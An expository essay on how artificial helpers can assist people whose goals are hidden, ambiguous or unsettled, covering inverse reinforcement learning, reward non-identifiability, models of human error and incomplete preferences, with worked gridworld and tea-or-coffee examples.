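# Helping agents whose goals are unknown or ambiguous

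## Helping without being told the goal

An artificial helper is a program or robot that acts for someone else's benefit, such as a shopping assistant, a warehouse robot or a teammate in a game. Setting one up is fairly simple when somebody has written down what the person wants. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training agents by trial, error and numerical reward), robotics and language models also study the harder case, in which the helper is not told the person's goal. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) ask whether an artificial agent can learn to assist others without knowing what they are trying to achieve.

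Their simplest test takes place on a small grid divided by a wall with a door in it. The recipient, the agent in need of help, is on one side. The helper is on the other side, along with an apple that the recipient wants. Only the helper can open the door, and it stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, so helping takes up the helper's time until the recipient gets through.

The apple is worth one point to the recipient and nothing to the helper. The helper observes both agents' positions, the state of the door, and whether the apple is still there, but nothing in those observations marks the apple as the recipient's goal. A person looking at the grid would guess the goal at once because people know about apples, but the helper starts without that knowledge.

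### The missing score

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's behaviour to raise a score, and someone has to choose that score. The choice is easy when the recipient's goal is known, because the helper can be given a point whenever the recipient gets the apple. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained one helper this way for comparison, and its recipient always succeeded. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) makes the same point more generally. If designers knew a person's utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome based on how much the person values it), they could train the helper on it directly. In practice they rarely know it, and a consistent one may not exist.

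The specification problem is that the helper should maximise the recipient's goal, but the designer doesn't know what that goal is. The designer can guess, but guesses easily go wrong. Suppose the designer of the door scenario decides that the recipient probably wants company, and rewards the helper for standing close to it. The trained helper will walk up to the wall and wait there, away from the switch, with the door shut. A better learning algorithm wouldn't fix this, because the helper would still be learning from the wrong reward.

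### Hidden, ambiguous and unsettled goals

The situations in which a helper does not know the goal can be quite different, and the remedy depends on which one the helper is in.

The goal may be hidden, meaning that the recipient has a definite goal but the helper doesn't know what it is. There is then a right answer, even if it is hard to find. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The person knows which shape they are building, but the robot has only a probability for each. The goal is also hidden in the door scenario.

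An instruction can also fit several goals. If the grid had two doors and the recipient called out "open the door", the helper would not know which one to open, though the recipient could easily clarify if asked. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) examines how language models handle requests that leave out details, depend on unstated context or allow several readings. A model that answers with its best guess has made an assumption about the user's intent, and the user may never notice. The models in the study could often identify a request as ambiguous when the researchers asked them to judge it, but otherwise they did not mention the ambiguity.

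Asking helps much less when the recipient's goal is unsettled. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe a user who asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft wrong somehow, and requests "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what kind of tone, but the user cannot say because they do not yet have one in mind. They find a very emotional draft too much and the next one too distant, and arrive at something restrained but still revealing only after several more turns.

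In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) find the same thing in shopping. A first-time buyer of hiking boots can state a size and a price but has no view on tread depth, having never heard that it matters. To see how common this is, the researchers had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each of them about ten features. Participants could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation.

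That is decent evidence that people often lack a ready answer, even about knitwear. It is weaker evidence about where their eventual answers came from, because any non-empty reply counted as a preference. Participants may have discovered a taste they already had, or made one up on the spot because the researcher expected an answer.

If people construct their goals as they go, rather than discovering goals they already have, a helper that shows them options also influences what those goals become. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, rather than having them as basic facts. Kim and colleagues grant that some users may start with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence over where they end up.

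Their formal model leaves out that possibility, though. The simulated user has a fixed tree of intentions from the start and becomes aware of it branch by branch. Saracay and colleagues likewise assume a fixed target item behind the user's uncertainty. Both groups need something to score the assistant against, so they treat the unsettled goal as one that already exists but is hidden even from the user. Changing goals also make it unclear whether an assistant should serve the preferences a person had, has now or will have later, a question raised in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

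One recipient can present all of these difficulties. The boot buyer has not mentioned her price limit, her request for something "good in the mountains" fits several kinds of boot, and she has no opinion about tread.

### Why cooperative AI meets the problem

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It lists understanding other agents among the abilities this requires, and much of that understanding is knowing what the others want. Two parties who would both gain from cooperating can still end up worse off if one is unsure of the other's preferences.

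In principle, an agent could manage without this knowledge if it could predict everything the other would do. Dafoe and colleagues think such prediction is generally implausible from behaviour alone, because nobody can observe a strategy directly and most games allow too many strategies. An agent often does better to learn the causes of behaviour, including preferences. But people probably cannot fully state their preferences on broad matters, and may not be conscious of all of them. They may also have reason to misreport their preferences where interests conflict. The recipient at the door has no such reason, so the scenario is an easy case in at least that respect.

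Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between one person and one machine "vertical" and assign it to AI safety and alignment. They use "cooperative AI" for "horizontal" coordination, which involves two or more parties with their own interests. The two overlap in practice, since a machine that deals with others on someone's behalf has to understand what that person wants.

### Infer, ask, or widen the options

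A helper can infer the goal from what the recipient does, revising its probabilities after each action, as in the assistance games of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where both players work towards an objective that only the human knows. It can also ask, like the software agent in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), which asks the user a follow-up question when an attempted action fails because it lacks information. A third approach, goal-agnostic help, widens the recipient's options without estimating the goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues train the helper to increase the number of states the recipient can reach, and *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trains it to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of control over the environment.

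Any of these approaches could lead a helper to open the door. One helper sees the recipient pushing towards the doorway and concludes that it wants to get through. Another asks and learns that the recipient wants the apple. A third opens the door because the recipient can then reach more of the grid, without learning that it wants the apple.

### States, policies and rewards

The research on all three routes shares a small mathematical vocabulary.

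A *state* describes the situation at one moment, completely enough to determine what can happen next. In the door scenario, it consists of the two agents' positions, whether the door is open and whether the apple is still there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a recipient's policy at a closed door might be to wait with probability 0.8 and step back with probability 0.2.

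A *reward function* assigns each state or action a number for how good it is. The recipient's reward is 1 for getting the apple and 0 otherwise. Agents usually multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an apple five steps away is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ now, so a policy that reaches the apple sooner gets a higher discounted reward.

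A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state description has to include any history that matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward function of this sort cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise. If the recipient cares whether the helper holds the door for as long as it promised to, the state has to contain a record of the promise.

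A Markov decision process has one decision-maker. As Littman (1994) observed in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it treats anyone else as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed using *Markov games* instead, in which several agents act on a shared state. In the general form, each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do. Littman studied two players with directly opposed goals, and helping is at the other extreme. The door scenario is a Markov game, and the specification problem is that the recipient's reward function is given but the helper's is not.

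Du and colleagues use a smaller framework in which the helper is the only decision-maker. Because the helper does not know how the person decides, they treat the person's actions as part of the transition probabilities. This is convenient, but it again assumes that the person's behaviour is fixed, and real people may well act differently once they notice that something is helping them.

### A model of imperfect choice

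Recipients make mistakes, and a helper that watches them needs some account of how. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*. Let $Q(a)$ be the value of action $a$, meaning the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking it. The probability of choosing $a$ is then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the available actions and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. Take two actions with values 1 and 0, and set $\beta = 1$. The better action has probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$ and the worse one 0.27. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, fifty-fifty. At $\beta = 5$ the better action has a probability of about 0.99, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the mistakes disappear.

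Only the difference in value between actions matters, so actions worth 10 and 9 are chosen with the same probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27. In this model, a mistake is therefore less likely the more value it loses, which seems roughly right for people.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the model to work by Luce in 1959, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard one. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume their recipient follows it. However, the model's errors are random, while human errors often lean in a consistent direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects and loss aversion as examples, and no value of $\beta$ can reproduce such biases.

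### Measuring variety and influence

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. If the recipient is equally likely to end up in any of four states, the entropy is 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions suffice to find out which. If it is certain to end up in one particular state, the entropy is 0. Probabilities matter as well as the number of states: with one state at 0.97 and three others at 0.01 each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, although all four remain possible.

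Entropy takes no account of where the variety comes from. Imagine that the floor under the recipient slides it to one of four cells at random, whatever it tries to do. Its next position still has 2 bits of entropy, and the recipient controls none of it. *Mutual information* picks out the controlled part. For an action $A$ and a resulting state $S$,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

where $H(S \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. On the sliding floor, knowing the action removes no uncertainty, so the mutual information is $2 - 2 = 0$ bits.

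Suppose the recipient is in front of the door and is equally likely to step forward or stay put. While the door is shut, both actions leave the recipient where it was, so the mutual information is 0. When the helper opens the door by standing on the switch, the two actions lead to different cells and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the door is faulty and jams half the time, the mutual information is about 0.31 bits, because the recipient's choice still affects where it ends up, but less reliably.

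## Why behaviour does not reveal a goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard method for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Ng and Russell first formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It starts from the person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, uses driving as its example. Anyone writing a self-driving car's reward function by hand would have to list everything that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. The inverse method instead starts from recordings of people driving. It describes each situation by features, such as average speed, and searches for weights on those features that make the recorded driving score better than the alternatives.

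A helper needs the recipient's reward function because copying the recipient's behaviour may not help. If the recipient in the door scenario keeps walking up to the closed door, the helper should go to the switch, but a helper that copied the recipient would walk up to the door too. The helper also needs the right reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a false account of someone's motives does no harm in a program that only has to imitate them, as long as the imitation is good. The account does need to be correct if the program has to find out what the person wants.

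### One behaviour, many reward functions

Any behaviour is consistent with many possible goals. For example, a reward that is zero everywhere fits all possible behaviour, because every policy scores zero and is therefore optimal. Such a reward gives the helper no information about what the person wants.

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit. Let $a_1$ be the action the person takes in each state, $P_a$ the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ the list of rewards, one per state. The behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

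$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The part $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of each state if the person carries on as observed. The whole expression compares where the chosen action leads, on average, with where the alternative leads, and the condition is that the alternative is never better. Zero rewards pass, and so does any reward that is the same in every state.

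Ng and Russell added criteria for choosing among the reward functions that fit the behaviour. Their algorithm favours a reward function that makes the chosen action beat the next best one by a wide margin, with a penalty that keeps most rewards at zero. These criteria exclude the degenerate answers, but the behaviour itself doesn't support the choice. The algorithm may infer a clear preference for a person who was nearly indifferent between two options.

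Very different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes two ways to change a reward function without changing the best policy. One is to multiply all rewards by a positive number. The other is to add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The paper proves that any other change can alter the best policy in some environment.

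Suppose the recipient steps into the doorway and from there to the apple, which is worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The total discounted reward is 0.9. Now let $\Phi$ be 2 for the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Stepping into the doorway earns $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, and going on to the apple earns $1 - 2 = -1$, so the discounted total is again $1.8 - 0.9 = 0.9$. Staying in the doorway earns $-0.2$ per step, and if the recipient stays forever, these discounted losses exactly cancel the 1.8. The best behaviour hasn't changed, although the new rewards look like those of someone who loves doorways and dislikes apples.

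### When the ambiguity does harm

More observation would not settle which set of rewards is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. The paper adds that this may not matter, because if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision, the helper can use any of them. For planning a route through that grid, the doorway-lover's rewards would work as well as the apple-lover's.

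A recipient who makes mistakes can reveal more about their goal than one who acts perfectly. If the helper knows that the recipient is Boltzmann-rational and knows $\beta$, it can rule out the zero reward, under which the recipient would choose at random. At $\beta = 1$, the helper can even infer from a 73 to 27 split between two actions how much better one is than the other. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole in the floor and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the helper can't tell which one they prefer, while an overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward. The helper can learn from this only if it knows that the person is overoptimistic.

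For the usual models of choice, including Boltzmann rationality, Skalse and Abate find the remaining ambiguity harmless as long as the helper uses the reward in the environment where it was inferred. They can't guarantee that the reward carries over to a new environment. This is a problem for a helper because its job is often to change the environment.

Suppose a drinks machine has one button, which gives tea half the time and coffee the other half. Somebody presses it regularly, and a helper works out that each press is worth 0.5 to them on average. Tea may be worth 1 and coffee 0, or the other way round. While the machine stays as it is, the difference doesn't affect what the person should do. But a helper that can repair the machine to give only one drink needs to know which drink the person values, and it can't learn that from watching them press the button.

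The remedy is to watch the same person in several environments, for instance at a second machine that gives mostly tea. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments are different enough, what is learned from them is guaranteed to transfer to new ones, even if the reward function stays partly unknown. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists non-identifiable rewards among the method's general limitations.

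### What someone wants and how well they pursue it

All this assumes that the helper knows how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which converts the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's skills and biases. The helper sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

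Take someone who always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What the helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent tea lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the better drink | Tea |
| Perfectly mistaken coffee lover | −1 | 0 | Takes the worse drink | Coffee |
| Person of pure habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards | Either |

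Watching for another month won't separate the three explanations, since they all predict tea every time. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, and the problem remains. Varying the environment helped with the drinks machine but may not help here, because a person who always chooses the worse option does so at every machine. If answers to questions count as behaviour, the mistaken coffee lover will also say "tea" when asked.

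Any behaviour is provably compatible with any reward function, because for any policy there is a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward function is.

A cautious helper can't avoid the problem by hedging either. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A helper that always brings tea could lose 2 compared with the best choice. One that tosses a coin gets 0 on average, so its average loss is 1 whichever drink was right. That is half the worst possible loss, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one without further assumptions, according to a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that Armstrong and Mindermann apply here.

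Nobody seriously believes in the perfectly mistaken coffee lover, but the theorem is only about which explanations are possible, not which are likely. It is hard to say why we reject this explanation, since the reason can't come from the behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, because the bad explanations are among the simplest available. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

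Any pair of planner and reward function that explains the behaviour also contains it, because applying the planner to the reward function gives back the policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The person of habit is the policy plus an instruction to follow it. The competent tea lover is the policy plus a rule that gives one point for doing what the policy does, and a planner that chooses whatever earns the point. The mistaken coffee lover is the competent tea lover with a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner. The same change turns any sensible account of a person into its opposite and adds only a few symbols.

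They also argue that a sensible account is longer than these, because it would have to include how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would also have to include a judgment about which choices were mistakes, and people disagree about that, both between cultures and within them.

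Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture, though I don't think much depends on it. The rest of the argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single character.

 Even if the sensible account were among the shortest, its mirror image would be about as short, and the two recommend opposite help.

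People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. One example would be the belief that most adults can pick the drink they like.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning could also help identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a very strong hand. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because his confidence suggests he has a better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her calculations differ, so an observer who could read them could tell which goal she has. The observer would still have to know what the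 symbols in the calculations stand for, which is much harder with a brain than with a program.

### Assuming or learning the errors

One response is to build assumptions about human error into the model, though the model then covers only the errors its designers thought to include. For example, most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people discount the future by a constant factor per step, but behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. Evans and colleagues built a model with approximately hyperbolic discounting, and Singh and colleagues built models of people who are sensitive to risk.

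Researchers can also try to learn people's errors from data, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) did in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They learned the model of choice and the reward function in two separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties. To learn how a person errs, a program must still either know what the person wants in some tasks or start by assuming the person is roughly rational.

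People's choices also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error treats a person's policy as fixed over time. Someone new to a tea shop tries teas they turn out to dislike, so a helper that treats each early order as a considered choice will misjudge their taste. The paper's method infers the rewards of a person who is still learning and assumes less about how they learn than earlier work did.

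### How wrong the model can be

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this mathematically. Let $f$ be the helper's model of how rewards produce behaviour, and $g$ the way the person really chooses. The main requirement in their definition of robustness is that

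$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$$

If the helper attributes the behaviour to $R_1$ when the true reward function is $R_2$, the two must be within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other. The distance $d$ has to reflect how the reward functions rank the available choices. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for tea are numerically close, but if the other drink has a reward of 0, tea is the better choice under the first and the worse choice under the second. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

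Research has found that the usual models for inferring reward from behaviour tolerate some kinds of error but are highly sensitive to others. A small error in the discount factor, or in the assumptions about how the environment works, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

Suppose a person can have tea now, worth 1, or coffee in 20 steps, worth 2. Their discount factor is 0.9, so at the moment of choice the coffee is worth $2 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.24$, and with $\beta = 1$ they take the tea 68 percent of the time. The helper knows $\beta$ and the value of tea, but believes the discount factor is 0.95. From the 68 percent it correctly works out that the delayed coffee is worth 0.24 now. It then divides by $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ and concludes that coffee is worth 0.68. If this helper could bring either drink at once, it would bring tea, although the person would prefer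 coffee.

These results describe what can go wrong, not how often it does. The experiments in *Human irrationality* are more encouraging. Skalse and Abate report that wrong models of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward in these experiments, but that the errors shrank as the models improved. That gives some reason to keep refining the models, even if no refinement comes with a guarantee.

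### When the true goal is not on the list

A helper with a perfect model of human choice can still fail if it never considers the right goal. In practice, it compares a limited set of candidate goals, and revising their probabilities cannot add one that is missing. Skalse and Abate's robustness analysis assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates.

Suppose a helper in a kitchen considers two goals, tea and coffee, and thinks them equally likely. The person wants to fill a hot-water bottle. They boil the kettle and move about without opening either tin, but stay nearer the tea. Each of five movements has a probability of 0.02 if the goal is tea and 0.01 if it is coffee. The odds are then $2^5 = 32$ to 1 for tea, so the helper is wrongly 97 percent sure that the person wants tea.

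Both candidate goals predicted the movements badly, which was a warning sign. A helper could become less confident when none of its candidate goals fits. But a bad fit might also mean that the person wants tea and is going about it clumsily, so the helper could again confuse what the person wants with how competent they are.

A helper's list of possible goals can also be incomplete because the features it uses to describe them are incomplete. If the helper describes drinks only by taste and temperature, no set of weights can express a wish to avoid caffeine. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that features inevitably miss things the expert cared about. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward function that omits some relevant features can produce a policy that is arbitrarily bad according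 to the full reward function. Du and colleagues give a gridworld example in which a helper that infers goals ends up blocking the true goal.

Adding candidate goals makes it less likely that the true one is missing, but harder to distinguish them by the agent's behaviour. If the list includes every possible reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies, and behaviour alone cannot identify the true one.

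### Acting on partial knowledge

A helper can keep the whole set of reward functions that fit the evidence instead of settling on one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared bound $\epsilon$ on how much reward they lose through mistakes. A reward function stays in the set if every demonstrator's loss under it is within their bound, so a new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

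If the tea drinker's rewards for tea and coffee are non-negative and add up to 1, a bound of 0.1 means that coffee can be worth at most 0.55. This rules out a devoted coffee lover, but not someone who likes both equally or slightly prefers coffee. Behaviour alone could not rule out the coffee lover; that took the bound, which is an assumption about the drinker's competence. If the bound is too small, the method can rule out the true reward function.

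Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set can narrow to the right reward functions even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrations are diverse enough. Their experiments, on a grid and in fine-tuning a language model, were consistent with the theory. However, the demonstrators must all share one true reward function. That is plausible for several people performing the same warehouse task, but less so when an agent is helping one person with their own particular tastes.

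The possible goals that remain may still be enough to act on. If the kitchen helper adds the hot-water bottle to its list, all three goals call for a full kettle, so it can fill the kettle without knowing which goal is right. But it can't yet open the tea tin. Even filling the kettle depends on having ruled out that the person systematically does the opposite of what they want, because such a person would prefer the kettle left empty.

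## Preferences with gaps

Inverse reinforcement learning represents what a person wants by assigning numbers to options. It therefore assumes that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or values them equally, even if the helper never finds out which. But people choosing between two careers, for example, often seem neither to prefer one nor to value them equally.

### Completeness and transitivity

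Decision theorists call this assumption *completeness*: for any two options A and B, a person prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. These are two of the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, and the other two concern gambles. The theorem proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if they were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. People's choices sometimes violate transitivity too, but those violations involve conflicting preferences rather than missing ones.

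Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a missing preference a *preferential gap*. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither, without liking the two equally. They cite empirical work by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have such gaps.

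### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument for gaps starts from a choice that looks like a tie. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher. Suppose a person has thought about both and ranks neither above the other. Then the law firm adds $1,000 to the salary, which makes the legal career slightly better than it was, but the person still doesn't rank it above philosophy. The two careers were therefore not equally good to them, because improving one of two equally good options makes it better than the other.

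Someone choosing between two identical jobs at two law firms would behave differently, and take the extra $1,000 at once. That person was indifferent.

Chang adds in *Hard Choices* (2017) that every comparison in the argument must concern the same thing, such as how good each option is as a career. Otherwise the raise might improve the job in a way irrelevant to the original comparison. She traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and notes that Leonard Savage used a related test in 1954 to tell preference from indifference in people's behaviour.

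If the recipient is indifferent between the options, the helper can pick whichever is cheaper or quicker to provide. If there is a gap in the recipient's preferences, a small saving isn't enough to make them prefer one option, so a helper that chooses on that basis has made the choice for them.

### Gap or ignorance

On the epistemic reading, the person prefers one of the options but doesn't know which, so there is no gap. This explains their answers just as well. Suppose they prefer one career by the equivalent of up to $20,000 a year but can't tell which. They still wouldn't know after hearing that law now pays $1,000 more. The argument also relies on options that differ in many ways at once, which is where people are most likely to be unsure. And some apparent gaps do close with information. The sweater shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study could usually state a preference after they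 had seen examples.

Chang calls this objection simple but powerful, and replies with a case where ignorance is hard to believe. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. Nobody knows better than you how the drinks taste to you, so it is unclear what fact you could be missing. One philosopher suggested to her that your memory of the coffee might have faded by the time you try the tea. She answers that the example works equally well with two dresses hanging side by side.

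That reply is convincing for tastes, but a sceptic could still insist that careers are different, since people do get their own futures wrong. Chang has a more abstract argument for such cases. Law is worse than philosophy if the legal salary is low enough, and better if it is high enough. It seems implausible that a single dollar could take law from worse to better, so at some salary in between, it must be neither. But it can't be equally good at that salary either. If it were, 50 cents less would make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better after all.

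A defender of the epistemic reading can answer that some particular dollar makes the difference but nobody knows which. The argument also resembles the puzzle about how many hairs a man can have and still be bald, so the trouble may be that "better" is vague. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, claims that the argument can't be used to distinguish incomparable options from this kind of vagueness. Chang grants that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but she argues separately against that explanation. She thinks the options are comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

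Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still seem hard. According to Wang, most philosophers in the field attribute the difficulty to the values at stake, and only a minority attribute it to a lack of knowledge.

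A helper can act without settling this dispute. It can supply information, which will help if the person was merely unsure. If they still have no preference afterwards, the helper has none to act on, whichever reading is right.

### Several utility functions at once

Economists have worked on dropping completeness since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann published *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. One way to represent a person with gaps is by a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions instead of a single one. The person ranks A at least as high as B only if all the functions agree:

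$$A \succeq B \iff u(A) \ge u(B) \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

The person prefers A to B if every function in the set ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks it higher. They are indifferent if every function ranks the two equally. There is a gap if some function ranks A higher and another ranks B higher, so gaps cannot arise when the set contains only one function.

Wang takes an interpretation of the set from the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, in which each function represents a ranking that the person could permissibly hold.

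Suppose the person choosing a career cares about salary and how interesting the work is. One utility function, $u_1$, gives salary a weight of 0.6 and interest 0.4. The other, $u_2$, reverses the weights.

| Option | Salary score | Interest score | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law with a raise | 8.5 | 4 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

Both functions rank law with a raise above law without one, so a helper can negotiate the raise before the person has decided on a career. But the functions disagree about philosophy and law, with or without the raise, so they give the helper no guidance on which career to favour. The salary score would have to rise above 10 for both functions to favour law.

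A helper that averaged the two functions would give law and philosophy 6.0 each, and law with a raise 6.25, so it would recommend law because of the small raise. This treats the gap as a tie, which the small-improvement argument shows is a mistake.

The set resembles the one Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use to track possible reward functions, but they assume one of the candidates is true. Further evidence can rule out the others, and until then it is reasonable to weight each candidate by its probability. When a person's preferences have a gap, more evidence about the person won't single out one function, because they don't rank the options by any one of them.

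It is also unclear how a designer should choose the set. If it contains very different weights, the functions will rarely agree, and if the weights are nearly the same, most gaps disappear. In the career example, the gap ends at a salary score of exactly 10, but people's feelings about their careers are not that precise.

### Can someone exploit the gaps?

A common objection is that gaps leave a person open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off. Suppose the person has the law job with the raise. Someone offers to swap it for the philosophy job, and since they prefer neither, they agree. Next they are offered the law job without the raise, and again they have no preference, so they agree. They now have a job they like less than the one they started with. Gustafsson (2022) uses this kind of argument to defend completeness, then relies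 on completeness to defend the other three axioms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond by citing Thornley (2023) and Petersen (2023). The trades harm the person only if they ignore what they have already given up. Thornley points out that the person can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option they like less than one they turned down earlier. The person gave up law with a raise, so they refuse law without it and keep the philosophy job. Petersen turns this into a formal rule for choosing over time and argues that it protects against money pumps.

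The rule makes choices depend on the past. Someone who was a philosopher from the start could accept the law job without the raise, while the person in the example must refuse it, although both now have the same job and the same offer. This conflicts with a principle Gustafsson accepts, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule's success is a reason to doubt the principle. They add that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences, only preferences whose gaps could be filled in without contradiction. The preferences in the career example meet this requirement, since either utility function would fill in the gaps.

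The answer seems good enough for a helper that trades on someone's behalf, as long as it records what it has turned down. A helper that forgets everything between conversations could still lose the raise.

### Why maximising agents miss hard choices

Wang calls options with a gap between them *incommensurable*, and argues that current AI agents cannot recognise them. Chang uses the word differently, for things that have no common unit of measurement, which people can often still rank. For example, apple pie and a lifetime's achievement have no common unit, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life.

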